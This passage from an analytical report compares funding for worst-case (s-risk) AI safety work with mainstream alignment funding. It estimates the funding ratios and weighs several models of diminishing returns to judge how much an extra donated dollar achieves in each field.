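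Another entrant argued that some actions have features that tend to preserve their benefits. Education, for example, helps people notice and correct mistakes, and even selfish people have a reason to end the worst consequences of their actions. This argument would favour training researchers over promoting a particular safeguard. It is less reassuring about the animals and artificial minds that Baumann worried about, since selfish people would have no such reason to help them.

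The researcher Jesse Clifton has instead suggested setting aside the effects one can't weigh and acting on the rest. DiGiovanni objects that the answer depends on how one divides up the effects. Even if the method works, it seems to favour helping people now, since almost all the value of worst-case work lies in the effects that a donor using it would set aside.

The competition drew 76 essays, but its three judges, who included Clifton and DiGiovanni, said that their minds had not changed significantly. (They were hardly neutral, though they did see some promise in the winning entries.)

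A donor who accepts DiGiovanni's argument can't appeal to neglectedness, because knowing that an effect is 100 times larger doesn't help the donor tell whether it is good or bad. But the argument doesn't support mainstream alignment work either. DiGiovanni applies it even to saving the money, because other people might do the same and leave urgent work unfunded, and to paying for more research, because that might draw attention to a worse intervention. He suggests relying on values that never depended on total consequences, such as integrity and care for loved ones.

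## How large the funding gap is

A donor who still thinks such comparisons are possible can replace the invented $200 million and $2 million in the running example with real figures. In the most recent data, the gap is between 13 to 1 and about 470 to 1, depending mostly on what counts as worst-case work and also on the year.

### What the s-risk organizations spend

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) spent £2,355,759 in 2024 (about $3.1 million at $1.33 to the pound), according to *Center on Long-term Risk*, its entry on the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales. CLR spent £2.01 million in 2023 and £1.72 million in its first accounting period, which lasted almost 18 months, from July 2021 to the end of 2022.

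CLR had assets of £2.64 million at the end of 2024, enough for a little over 13 months of spending, according to Open Charities' *Center on Long-term Risk*, which reproduces data from the register. Its income fell 24%, from £3.04 million in 2023 to £2.31 million in 2024.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is far smaller. In *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it set a goal of $200,000 for 2026, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff, and said that all its money came from individual donors. When CRS (2025) made a similar appeal on the EA Forum, a reader asked how a "now-seven-person org" could have such a low budget. The two organizations together spend roughly $3.3 million a year, if CLR spent about as much in 2025 as in 2024 and CRS's 2025 spending was close to its goal for 2026.

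Larger funders support the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's *Transparency* (2026) names four institutional donors, which are Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Community Foundation Ireland. SFF, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, gave CLR $200,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*. That was about 0.6% of the funding SFF recommended that year.

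Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, has close ties to the s-risk community. Its founders include David Althaus, co-author of the 2016 essay on astronomical suffering, and Jonas Vollmer, one of CLR's trustees. It gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026). Paying for everything CLR did would have taken only about a tenth of that, so at least nine tenths went elsewhere, including to work on AI misuse, AI welfare and animal welfare.

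This bears on the selection objection. Indifference to suffering can hardly explain Macroscopic's choices, and neither can ignorance of the subject. It may think CLR has all the money it can use well, or that other projects reduce the worst risks more cheaply. Either would be a reason to expect less from an extra dollar to CLR than the size of the gap suggests. (Macroscopic may also leave room for other donors on purpose, so that CLR doesn't depend on one source.)

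### What other funders spend on AI safety

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* was for some time the standard source on mainstream spending. He last updated it in January 2025 with data for 2024, and funding has grown so fast since then that his totals are now mainly of historical interest. A more recent source is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated on November 1, 2026. The table gives its figures for every funder it profiles except Macroscopic, which belongs partly on the worst-case side of the comparison.

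| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million | Public grant lists; a staff member's post |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A staff member's post; hiring materials since removed |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A job advertisement |
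| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Manifund's estimate; private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | An announcement; Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly public records and extrapolation |
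| **Total** | **$536 million** | **$1,752 million** | |

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses. Some money appears twice, because Coefficient funds organizations that make their own grants. Individual estimates have also changed a lot. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the summer, listed Longview's expected giving for 2026 as $350 million and SFF's as $30 million. The total has changed much less because these revisions mostly offset one another.

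A more serious difficulty is that the $536 million covers more than mainstream alignment work. It includes a good deal of policy work, and some of Coefficient's share comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower total of $351 million for the funder's 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and supporting people who want to enter the field). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety research alone at $157 million, spread over more than 200 grants.

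The $157 million figure is the closest to this report's definition of mainstream alignment work, although it leaves out every other funder. It is about 48 times the two s-risk organizations' $3.3 million, while the broad total is about 160 times that amount. The invented ratio of 100 falls between these two ratios.

Single grants also show the difference in scale. The research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, nearly ten times what CLR spends in a year. Kairos, founded in mid-2024 to bring new people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years.

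### Three definitions of worst-case work

Counting only self-described s-risk organizations is easiest, but it leaves out work that many s-risk researchers consider central. The Cooperative AI Foundation is the clearest borderline case, because someone could value the research it supports without having heard of s-risks. According to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), Macroscopic, then named the Center for Emerging Risk Research and later Polaris Ventures, committed $15 million to the foundation in 2021. Macroscopic also gave $3 million to help start a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither organization's yearly spending from these grants is public, but if both spread the money over five years, together they would spend about $3.6 million a year.

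In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined a larger effort with Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, none of them an s-risk organization. The foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* explains that studying the safety of individual AI models is not enough, because agents belonging to different people increasingly interact. Several mainstream donors were thus willing to pay for such work by 2026, at least when it concerned risks from ordinary commercial agents, although the foundation's earlier history had suggested that they might not be.

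The widest definition includes everything that could plausibly affect how bad an AI disaster would be. Here that means adding Macroscopic's grants and the work of Forethought, a research group that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. Forethought sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) for work on AI-enabled coups, digital rights and the governance of space. That request was for expansion, so it only roughly indicates the group's budget, but an error of a few million dollars would barely change the result.

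| What counts as worst-case work | Money in 2025 | Ratio in 2025 | Money in 2026 | Ratio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR and CRS only | $3.3 million | 160 | $3.7 million | 470 |
| Plus AI conflict and cooperation | $6.9 million | 78 | $17 million | 100 |
| Plus Macroscopic and Forethought | $41 million | 13 | $121 million | 14 |

The ratios compare each amount with the totals of $536 million and $1,752 million. For 2026, the table assumes that CLR raises the $400,000 it asked for and spends it on top of its 2024 budget, that the multi-agent fund pays out its full $10 million, and that the older cooperation grants continue at the same rate. It also assumes that Macroscopic reaches its planned maximum of $100 million.

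The last assumption is generous. Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes the $100 million as a ceiling for grants and investments combined, including those for animal welfare. If only half of Macroscopic's money in each year went to work that makes AI disasters less severe, the ratios in the bottom row would be 21 and 25. Some of its money also appears twice in the table because Macroscopic funds CLR, but this matters little compared with the uncertainty about which of its grants belong there.

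These totals exclude mainstream projects that happen to reduce severity. Applying the 10% overlap share used earlier would add $54 million to the bottom row for 2025 and lower the ratio from 13 to about 6.

### Counting people

The gap looks smaller when measured in people. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. The organization's profile of s-risks gives a 2022 estimate of fewer than 50 people worldwide working explicitly on reducing them. The ratio between the two estimates is at least 20 to 1.

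Staff numbers offer a partial check on the older estimate. CLR had 15 employees in its first accounts, 13 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The 2024 figure plus the seven people at CRS makes 24, though some of them work in operations or outreach and some may be part-time. Independent researchers and people at universities add to this total, so "fewer than 50" may still be about right. If the true number is close to 24, the ratio is about 42.

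The mainstream figure could be too low. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told a reader that he was "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned estimates from a superforecaster, which were still unpublished. If the mainstream figure were 2,000 people, the ratio would be between 40 and 83. Some of the disagreement is probably about whether to count people such as engineers who spend part of the week on a model's safety training.

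The ratio in dollars is higher than the ratio in people partly because s-risk organizations are cheap to run. CLR spends about $185,000 per employee, including overheads, and only five of its staff earned more than £60,000 in 2024. CRS expects $200,000 to pay for three full-time positions.

A dollar goes further in s-risk research only if new researchers there cost less than mainstream ones. Suppose mainstream work has 42 times as many people as s-risk research and costs four times as much per person, so its budget is 168 times as large. If the next s-risk researcher costs as little as the existing ones, a dollar also buys four times as much labour in the smaller field, and the donor's ratio is 168. If the next one costs as much as a mainstream researcher, that advantage disappears and the ratio is 42. For a charity that wants to hire machine-learning researchers, the ratio is probably closer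 to 42. Coefficient's chief executive says that some of the people his organization tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company.

### Counting everything spent so far

Yearly budgets overstate the gap if the larger field has grown faster, so it also helps to compare total funding to date. Trace, Manifund's grant database, records $3.5 billion in AI safety funding, with dated grants going back to 2007. Expected giving for 2026 alone is about half that amount.

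The equivalent total for s-risk work can only be estimated. CLR began in 2013 with volunteers and spent only $28,422 in 2014. Until the end of 2021 it was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity whose accounts also covered other activities. CLR's British accounts show about $8.1 million of spending up to the end of 2024. Adding $3.3 million for each of the next two years gives $14.7 million, which is too low because it leaves out the Swiss period. Assuming generously that s-risk organizations have spent $3.3 million every year since 2015, the total is about $40 million.

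The cumulative ratio is therefore between about 90 and 240, well below the 470 for 2026 alone. A donor using Cotton-Barratt's model should prefer the cumulative range. Someone who thinks AI research goes out of date quickly might give the 2026 figure more weight, since work on the systems of 2015 may no longer be of much use.

### What nobody publishes

The largest omission is AI companies' spending on their own safety research. Their safety staff belong in any count of people working on alignment, but the totals above exclude their salaries and computing costs. If the companies employed 300 safety researchers at $1 million each, this would add $300 million a year to the mainstream side and raise the 2025 ratio for CLR and CRS alone from 160 to about 250. The true amount could be several times larger or smaller. Some company research also probably makes failures less severe, so not all of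 this spending may belong on the mainstream side.

Manifund's table also leaves out government money. One example is the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years, which the table also omits.

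Public data cover only part of private philanthropy. Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest AI grants, including one of $160 million to an organization called Resolution. That grant would fund CLR at its present size for about 50 years. Longview has a private fund for work on digital minds, which could count as worst-case funding, but publishes no total for it. Counting most of the other missing money would widen the gap. The ratio of 160 for the s-risk organizations is therefore more likely too low than too high, while the ratio of 13 could err in either direction.

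### How the gap changed in 2026

Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said it was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year, and it had committed $352 million in August alone. This growth was faster than its leaders had expected. In March its chief executive had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start new organizations that could absorb money later.

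Timing explains part of the increase. Commitments often cover several years, as the grant to Kairos does, so they rise before spending does. If every grant lasted two years and recipients spent it evenly, yearly spending from Coefficient's grants would still have grown 2.6-fold, from about $260 million in 2025 to about $676 million in 2026.

CLR would have had to increase its spending from $3.1 million to almost $19 million to keep up with Coefficient's commitments since 2024. Its accounts and its plans for 2026 show no sign of growth on that scale. The gap roughly tripled for the s-risk organizations between 2025 and 2026, but it hardly changed for worst-case work in the broadest sense, because Macroscopic planned to expand about as fast as everyone else.

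How much a donor should care about the widening gap depends on how much mainstream spending also counts as worst-case work. If *M* is mainstream spending, *S* is dedicated worst-case spending and *f* is the share of *M* that overlaps, the funding ratio is *M* ÷ (*S* + *fM*). With no overlap, the ratio for CLR and CRS rises from 160 in 2025 to 470 in 2026. With a 1% overlap, it rises only from 62 to 83. With a 10% overlap, it barely changes, from 9.4 to 9.8, because the new mainstream money also funds so much incidental work on severity. At that overlap, the funding ratio stays below 10 however large the mainstream budget becomes. The donor's ratio is only about 4.9 in both years, because the next mainstream dollar would also fund some of this incidental work.

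## How returns change as a field grows

In 2025, AI safety as a whole received about 160 times as much money as the two s-risk organizations. That makes the next s-risk dollar 160 times as valuable only if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money a field already has. This holds if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of good, which is the assumption used in the running example. Cotton-Barratt makes the main theoretical case for logarithmic returns, starting from the premise that we don't know how hard a problem is.

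### A problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt supposes that every problem has a difficulty *D*, the amount of money needed to solve it. Spending less than *D* achieves nothing, and spending more adds nothing. For problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows even the order of magnitude of *D*. As a rough test of this ignorance, he asks whether a person would put more than a 30% chance on *D* lying between some amount and ten times that amount.

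Someone who passes the test can spread their uncertainty evenly over a logarithmic scale. They would then think *D* as likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. If the scale runs from *x* to *y*, the chance that spending *z* solves the problem is the share of the scale that *z* has covered:

ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*).

If the difficulty lies somewhere between $100,000 and $10 billion, the range spans about 16.6 doublings, so each doubling of spending adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of success. Spending $2 million gives a 26% chance and spending $200 million gives 66%. An extra $1 million adds 3.5 points at the lower level but only 0.04 points at the higher one. The slope of the formula is 1 ÷ [*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)], and since the logarithm is constant, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*z*, which explains the *k*/*z* in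 his estimate for fusion.

People who have spent *z* without solving the problem can also rule out every difficulty below *z*, which raises the next dollar's chance of success to 1 ÷ [*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)]. In the running example, if the two problems have the same range of possible difficulties, neither is solved, and the $2 million and $200 million are all anyone has ever spent on them, the ratio is 46 instead of 100. Mainstream researchers have ruled out more of the possible difficulties, so their next doubling of spending is more likely to succeed. Cotton-Barratt also considers a distribution with a longer tail, the Pareto distribution, in which the next dollar's chance is always a constant divided by *z*. If the constant is the same in both fields, the ratio is 100 again.

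All of this assumes that the problem has a solution. When a reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* raised this, the reply was to multiply the value of the work by the chance that a solution exists. If each problem had a 50% chance of being solvable before anyone began, the ratio rises from 46 to 77, because the larger field's longer record of failure is also stronger evidence that its problem can't be solved.

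In a later comment on the EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", which people can abandon once they understand a problem's structure. He gave the example of COVID-19. Nobody had spent anything on developing and distributing a vaccine when the disease appeared, but doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million was obviously not going to protect billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Parts of worst-case work could be similar. If a backup goal were useless without a $50 million test on a very large model, $2 million would have no chance of producing a usable one, however uncertain the rest of the research was.

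### Fields with many problems

Worst-case safety is a collection of problems, so Cotton-Barratt's extension of the model to whole fields is more relevant to it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems in a field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and that the hard ones are on average no more valuable to solve than the easy ones. For example, a field might have ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million. Researchers who start with the easiest will spend $1 million on the first ten, $10 million on the next ten and $100 million on the last ten. Each batch brings about the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before, so returns are roughly logarithmic.

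Researchers who knew the value and difficulty of every problem would start with those offering the most value for the effort, and he expects returns in that case, too, to be roughly logarithmic over a central range. Researchers who knew neither might work on everything at once, in which case returns fall a little more slowly. He modelled this second case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units would halve the marginal return, but in the spreadsheet it fell only by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that the slower decline matters much in practice. It occurred because the researchers were running out of problems and could concentrate on the few that remained, whereas real fields tend to find new questions as they grow.

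The model also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others, which may not be true of worst-case work. If one safeguard would prevent most of the suffering that AI could cause, returns would jump when somebody found it, and the model of a single problem would fit better.

For evidence, Cotton-Barratt looks at fields where resources have grown exponentially. If returns are logarithmic, such a field should progress at a steady rate. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported that first-rate discoveries accumulated linearly while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern. If funding for medical research grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by 6 months a decade, each 3% increase in funding adds 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14 months.

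Experience curves are also consistent with logarithmic returns, under two assumptions. Each time the total output of a product doubles, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. Logarithmic returns to effort spent on efficiency would produce this pattern if manufacturers put in that effort in proportion to what they produce, and if each breakthrough cuts the remaining cost by the same fraction.

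Cotton-Barratt made his prediction before he knew of Rescher's work, which counts somewhat in its favour. But his examples are mostly large fields observed over decades, during which much besides their budgets changed. He grants that drug development may have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of easy discoveries. None of his examples resembles a research field of a few dozen people.

How quickly returns diminish also depends on how one measures progress. In an EA Forum debate, one participant cited economists' findings that research productivity falls as fields advance. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another participant replied that each researcher now adds 58,000 times as many transistors per year, which looks like increasing returns. For a donor comparing probability with severity, the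 right measure is percentage change, as in the doubling figure, because expected harm is the product of the two. That measure supports diminishing returns, but not any particular rate.

### How the curve changes the ratio

If marginal returns fall as 1/*R*ᵃ, where *R* is a field's resources, an extra dollar achieves 100ᵃ times as much in a field with a hundredth of the funding. The framework sets *a* at 1 when it treats tractability as the same in both fields. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours' version doesn't account for how steeply returns diminish, although that steepness is why neglectedness matters at all.

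On an S-shaped curve, returns rise before they fall. In the table, the share of the problem solved on this curve is *R*² ÷ (*R*² + *K*²), where *K* is the budget that would solve half the problem. Both fields follow the same curve in each row.

| How returns behave | Donor's ratio |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic: marginal returns fall as 1/*R* | 100 |
| Square-root: marginal returns fall as 1/√*R* | 10 |
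| Linear: marginal returns are constant | 1 |
| S-shaped, *K* = $2 million | 250,000 |
| S-shaped, *K* = $20 million | 100 |
| S-shaped, *K* = $200 million | 0.04 |

If *K* is $200 million, the worst-case field is so low on the curve that an extra dollar achieves almost nothing, while mainstream work is near the steepest part, where the next dollar does 25 times as much good. If *K* is $2 million, mainstream work has almost nothing left to solve, and the next dollar does vastly more good in worst-case work. The next dollar does equal good in either field when *K* is about $67 million. Nobody knows what *K* is for either field.

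On this curve, which field is better to fund depends on the size of the grant. With *K* at $200 million, a donor with $10 million would achieve about seven times as much in mainstream work as in worst-case work. A donor with $200 million would achieve 1.7 times as much in worst-case work, because a grant that large would carry the small field through the steep part of its curve. The break-even grant is about $92 million.

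Some evidence supports the square-root row. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors in a field grows with the logarithm of its total contributors in mature fields and with the square root in young ones. Under square-root returns, a doubling solves a larger share of the problem in a big field than in a small one. The $2 million field is still 100 times as neglected as the larger field, but only a tenth as tractable. For the real gaps in 2025, square-root returns would reduce the ratio from 160 to about 13, or from 13 to 3.6 under the widest definition of worst-case work.

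Worst-case AI safety is young, so this finding is a reason, though not a strong one, to put less weight on the logarithmic row. Counting distinguished contributors measures progress only indirectly, as Cotton-Barratt points out, and mainstream alignment work is also quite young. He suggests only that the logarithmic law does not hold at either end of a field's life, with returns possibly higher than it predicts at the start and lower at the end.

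### How far tractability can vary

A defender of the original ratio might answer that tractability can't vary enough to cancel a very large funding gap. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the fullest argument for this. Its baseline is a problem that each doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. The author thinks most soluble problems are easier than that, and that with 1,000 times the resources humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis or starting a colony on Mars. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such problems are rare. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either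 direction.

If this is right, differences in tractability could at most cancel the hundredfold gap in the running example, and only if worst-case work were at the bottom of the range and mainstream work at the top. If worst-case work were at the bottom and mainstream work at the baseline, the gap would still be tenfold.

But the argument assumes logarithmic returns, so it can't be used to defend them. Its author lists several exceptions. Clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden costs about the same per truckload until the pile is gone, so a donor learns little from how much has already been spent. A commenter replied that only a limited number of trucks fit in a garden at once. Some problems may have no solution, and others have no known approach. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the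 rewards of success, because they had no way to begin.

One commenter argued that very neglected fields are exceptions too. Extreme neglect may be a sign of hidden obstacles, such as a law that prevents foreign money from reaching a good project, or of a lack of anyone to fund. The commenter had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for a funder and rejected it after failing to find any organization working on it. Money might eventually create such organizations, but the commenter saw no reason to expect the returns to be logarithmic. Worst-case AI safety has at least passed this stage, since two organizations already work on it.

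Another exchange under the same post was about a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. The author thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might stumble on a trick. The other participant thought it could easily be lower if the student had tried every known method and couldn't learn new ones. After going back and forth, the author said it depended on whether real research is more like the case where the student can learn. Worst-case researchers can borrow new methods from the much larger neighboring field, so they are more like the student who can keep learning.

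### Thresholds and set-up costs

Economists have reason to expect diminishing or constant returns in a competitive market, because a company whose unit costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and expand until those costs stop falling. An EA Forum contributor argued that charities face no such pressure. A research institute with increasing returns would have to persuade donors that its next million would achieve more than its last, and many donors don't choose on that basis. Charitable fields can therefore remain too small to be efficient.

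People in that debate most expected to find increasing returns in politics. A campaign to pass a law may change nothing until it persuades a majority of parliament. A new social norm may likewise need a critical mass of supporters before it can spread. Some of the work of suffering-focused organizations is of this sort, including Gloor's proposal to spread concern for all sentient beings. Fixed research costs are another source of increasing returns. Somebody has to pay to find out which health charity is best before a donor can fund it, so the first life saved costs more than later ones.

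Thresholds don't by themselves produce increasing returns in expectation. In Cotton-Barratt's model, money does no good until it reaches a threshold *D*, but uncertainty about *D* makes the expected returns logarithmic. Thresholds are a problem for a small field when people know they are far away, as with the vaccine. On this point, research is a better candidate for diminishing returns than political advocacy, because a researcher looking for a safe backup goal can't tell how much work remains, while a campaigner in parliament can count the votes still missing.

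A defender of diminishing returns in the same debate pointed out that rising returns can't continue for long. There may be a few chances to save a life for $100, but there can't be trillions of dollars' worth of them, because the world doesn't have that many people. The probability of a catastrophe also can't fall below zero. Even if each project has increasing returns for a while, a donor who funds the best projects first will see returns diminish across the field. The defender accepted that growing movements have "an element of compounding returns", since new members recruit others. The contributor answered that returns increase with scale only if each recruit also costs less to win over than the last.

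Saulius Šimčikas, an animal welfare researcher, raised a more practical objection based on his own work. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), he recalled finding issues that apparently nobody was working on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. He at first saw this neglect as an advantage but later recognized its drawbacks. Someone starting work on baitfish has to build knowledge from nothing, set up an organization in which everyone is a beginner, and persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of. A donor who wants to fund a suicide hotline, by contrast, can give money to people who already know how to run one.

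These costs would hurt small grants most. If the first $500,000 of any new worst-case project went on setup, a $1 million grant would add only $500,000 of useful work. That is 0.32 of a doubling instead of 0.585, and it would lower the grant's ratio from 81 to 45. A $600,000 grant would have a ratio of 16, and a $500,000 grant would add no useful work.

One commenter on the post replied that set-up costs should lower the estimate of tractability, since the first extra money solves less of the problem. Šimčikas agreed that the framework remains true by definition, but said people often apply it casually, and that it breaks down when a cause has no resources, because any increase is then infinite in percentage terms. Another commenter suggested measuring neglectedness as the percentage by which the donor's planned investment would increase a cause's resources, and warned against spreading money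 so thinly over new causes that none gets past its set-up costs. A donor who followed this advice might fund fewer worst-case projects with larger grants. Set-up costs would also qualify the earlier calculation that splitting $1 million among ten neglected areas did 20% more good than giving it all to one, since that calculation assumed that starting work in ten areas was free.

Someone else asked whether animal advocates could transfer their existing expertise. Šimčikas thought that some would transfer, such as experience lobbying legislators, but that campaigns aimed at companies would not work on baitfish sellers, whose customers don't care about animals. Worst-case researchers are probably better placed to draw on existing expertise, because many need the same technical skills as alignment researchers and can use the same AI models.

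Another commenter worried that AI research itself was on the flat part of an S-shaped curve, since nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and papers only led to more papers. That was a fair concern in 2020, but it is much weaker now because researchers who want to study how AI agents threaten or deceive one another can use existing systems.

Šimčikas thought his argument was minor and that the information gained from exploring a new cause could outweigh the set-up costs. He later applied the argument to wild animal welfare. He wrote in *saulius's Quick takes* that the field seemed "too neglected for us to have a huge impact right away", partly because people working on wild animals, unlike those working on farmed animals, didn't know which intermediate goals to pursue. Worst-case researchers have the same difficulty when they can't yet tell which safeguards would help.

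### Models of spending on AI safety

Researchers have written down explicit returns curves for work closer to AI, but the curves are mostly assumed. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats all AI safety funders as a single donor with $4 billion, who divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers. Research progress in a year is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending produces 23% more progress. Marginal returns are then proportional to one over spending to the power 0.7. If both fields in the running example followed this rule, the donor's ratio would be 25. Cook's 90% range for the exponent of 0.3 is 0.1 to 0.6, which gives ratios from 63 down to 6. He said he had thought about each of the model's inputs for "at least five minutes", and for some of them no longer than that.

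In the model, progress affects the outcome through "preparedness", which combines research and influence. The chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. Cook and Corlouer ran the model with different amounts of starting capital and calculated a score for each amount, which is roughly the chance of success, with later success discounted.

| Starting capital | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Gain per extra $1 million |
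|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.1% | | |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 1.3 points | 0.036 points |
| $400 million | 9.2% | 4.8 points | 0.013 points |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 22.5 points | 0.006 points |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 35.1 points | 0.001 points |

Returns diminish, because each extra dollar does less good as the total grows. But each tenfold increase in funding does more good than the one before, whereas under logarithmic returns every tenfold increase would do the same amount. A dollar does about 5.7 times as much good between $4 million and $40 million as between $400 million and $4 billion. On this evidence, a hundredfold funding gap would justify counting a dollar as doing about 6 times as much good in the smaller field. The comparison is loose, because the model has a single pool of funding and the donor is choosing between two fields. The model's inputs are also out of date, since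 more than half the wealth that Cook and Corlouer attributed to the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose companies collapsed a few weeks after they published.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) models risk reduction with a curve that is nearly straight at the budgets under discussion. He assumes that money can eliminate some share of the risk, and that what remains of that share shrinks exponentially with total spending. In his baseline, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. At that rate, $200 million a year for a decade is so little that the last dollar does almost exactly as much good as the first. If two fields were on this same curve, one with $2 million and the other with $200 million, the ratio of the good done by an extra dollar in each would be about 1.

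Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios. For the United States that is nearly $300 billion, more than 500 times what the funders in Manifund's table gave in 2025. His curve is better suited to the question of how much a country should spend than to the donor's question. He chose its shape for convenience and has no data on how effective the spending would be, so he tries values ranging from no effect to removing 99% of the avoidable risk by spending one year's GDP. His analysis does show that someone can believe AI safety is drastically underfunded without thinking that its smallest branch offers the best returns.

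These models don't measure the returns to AI safety research, and neither do Cotton-Barratt's. They suggest that, for a hundredfold funding gap, a ratio of 100 between marginal returns is near the top of the plausible range, unless almost no useful mainstream work is left. Square-root returns and the Cook and Corlouer model put the ratio somewhere between 6 and 25, which is still a considerable advantage if nothing else reduces it.

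### Money already spent and money still to come

The *R* in these formulas can include past and future resources as well as this year's budget. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that the marginal chance of success is proportional to one over all the resources that people will have devoted to a problem before they need the solution. That total includes past spending, because it has used up the easy discoveries, and future spending, because later researchers may solve the problem anyway. Baumann raised this worry about later work when he said that present neglect could be misleading.

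Suppose both fields in the running example have received their present budgets for ten years. If AGI arrives in five years and budgets stay the same, mainstream work will have had $3 billion in total and worst-case work $30 million, a ratio of 100. Now suppose AGI arrives in ten years and an alarming accident raises worst-case spending to $100 million a year for the last five years. The totals are then $4 billion and $530 million, a ratio of 7.5. A donor who considers the two cases equally likely should average the value of the next dollar over both, which gives a ratio of about 60. Averaging the totals first would give 12.5, which is too low because it understates how much the money would be worth if AGI came early and the influx never happened.

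Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following 50 years. He collected a handful of estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. In the median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, and the late problem would receive 10 times as many resources in total. Work on early arrival would also be 1.5 times as relevant, because people can better foresee what it will require. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable despite the lower probability.

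A second version of his model reversed the result. It assumes that work done today attracts more work later, so a field that is 1% larger now remains 1% larger until the solution is needed. In that case, only past spending matters, not future spending.

The median estimate was that the early problem had received a third as much past work as the late one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so on this version work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions, and that work on the late problem should aim largely at attracting more people. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives another reason to question favouring early scenarios. If AI companies automate their research later than 2027, governments and businesses will have had longer to get used to AI, and progress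 afterwards will probably be slower.

Applying the growth version to worst-case work means comparing totals to date. By that measure, the s-risk organizations are behind by a factor of 90 to 240. The growth version also favours grants that bring in new researchers over grants for a single project, provided the newcomers still have time to become useful.

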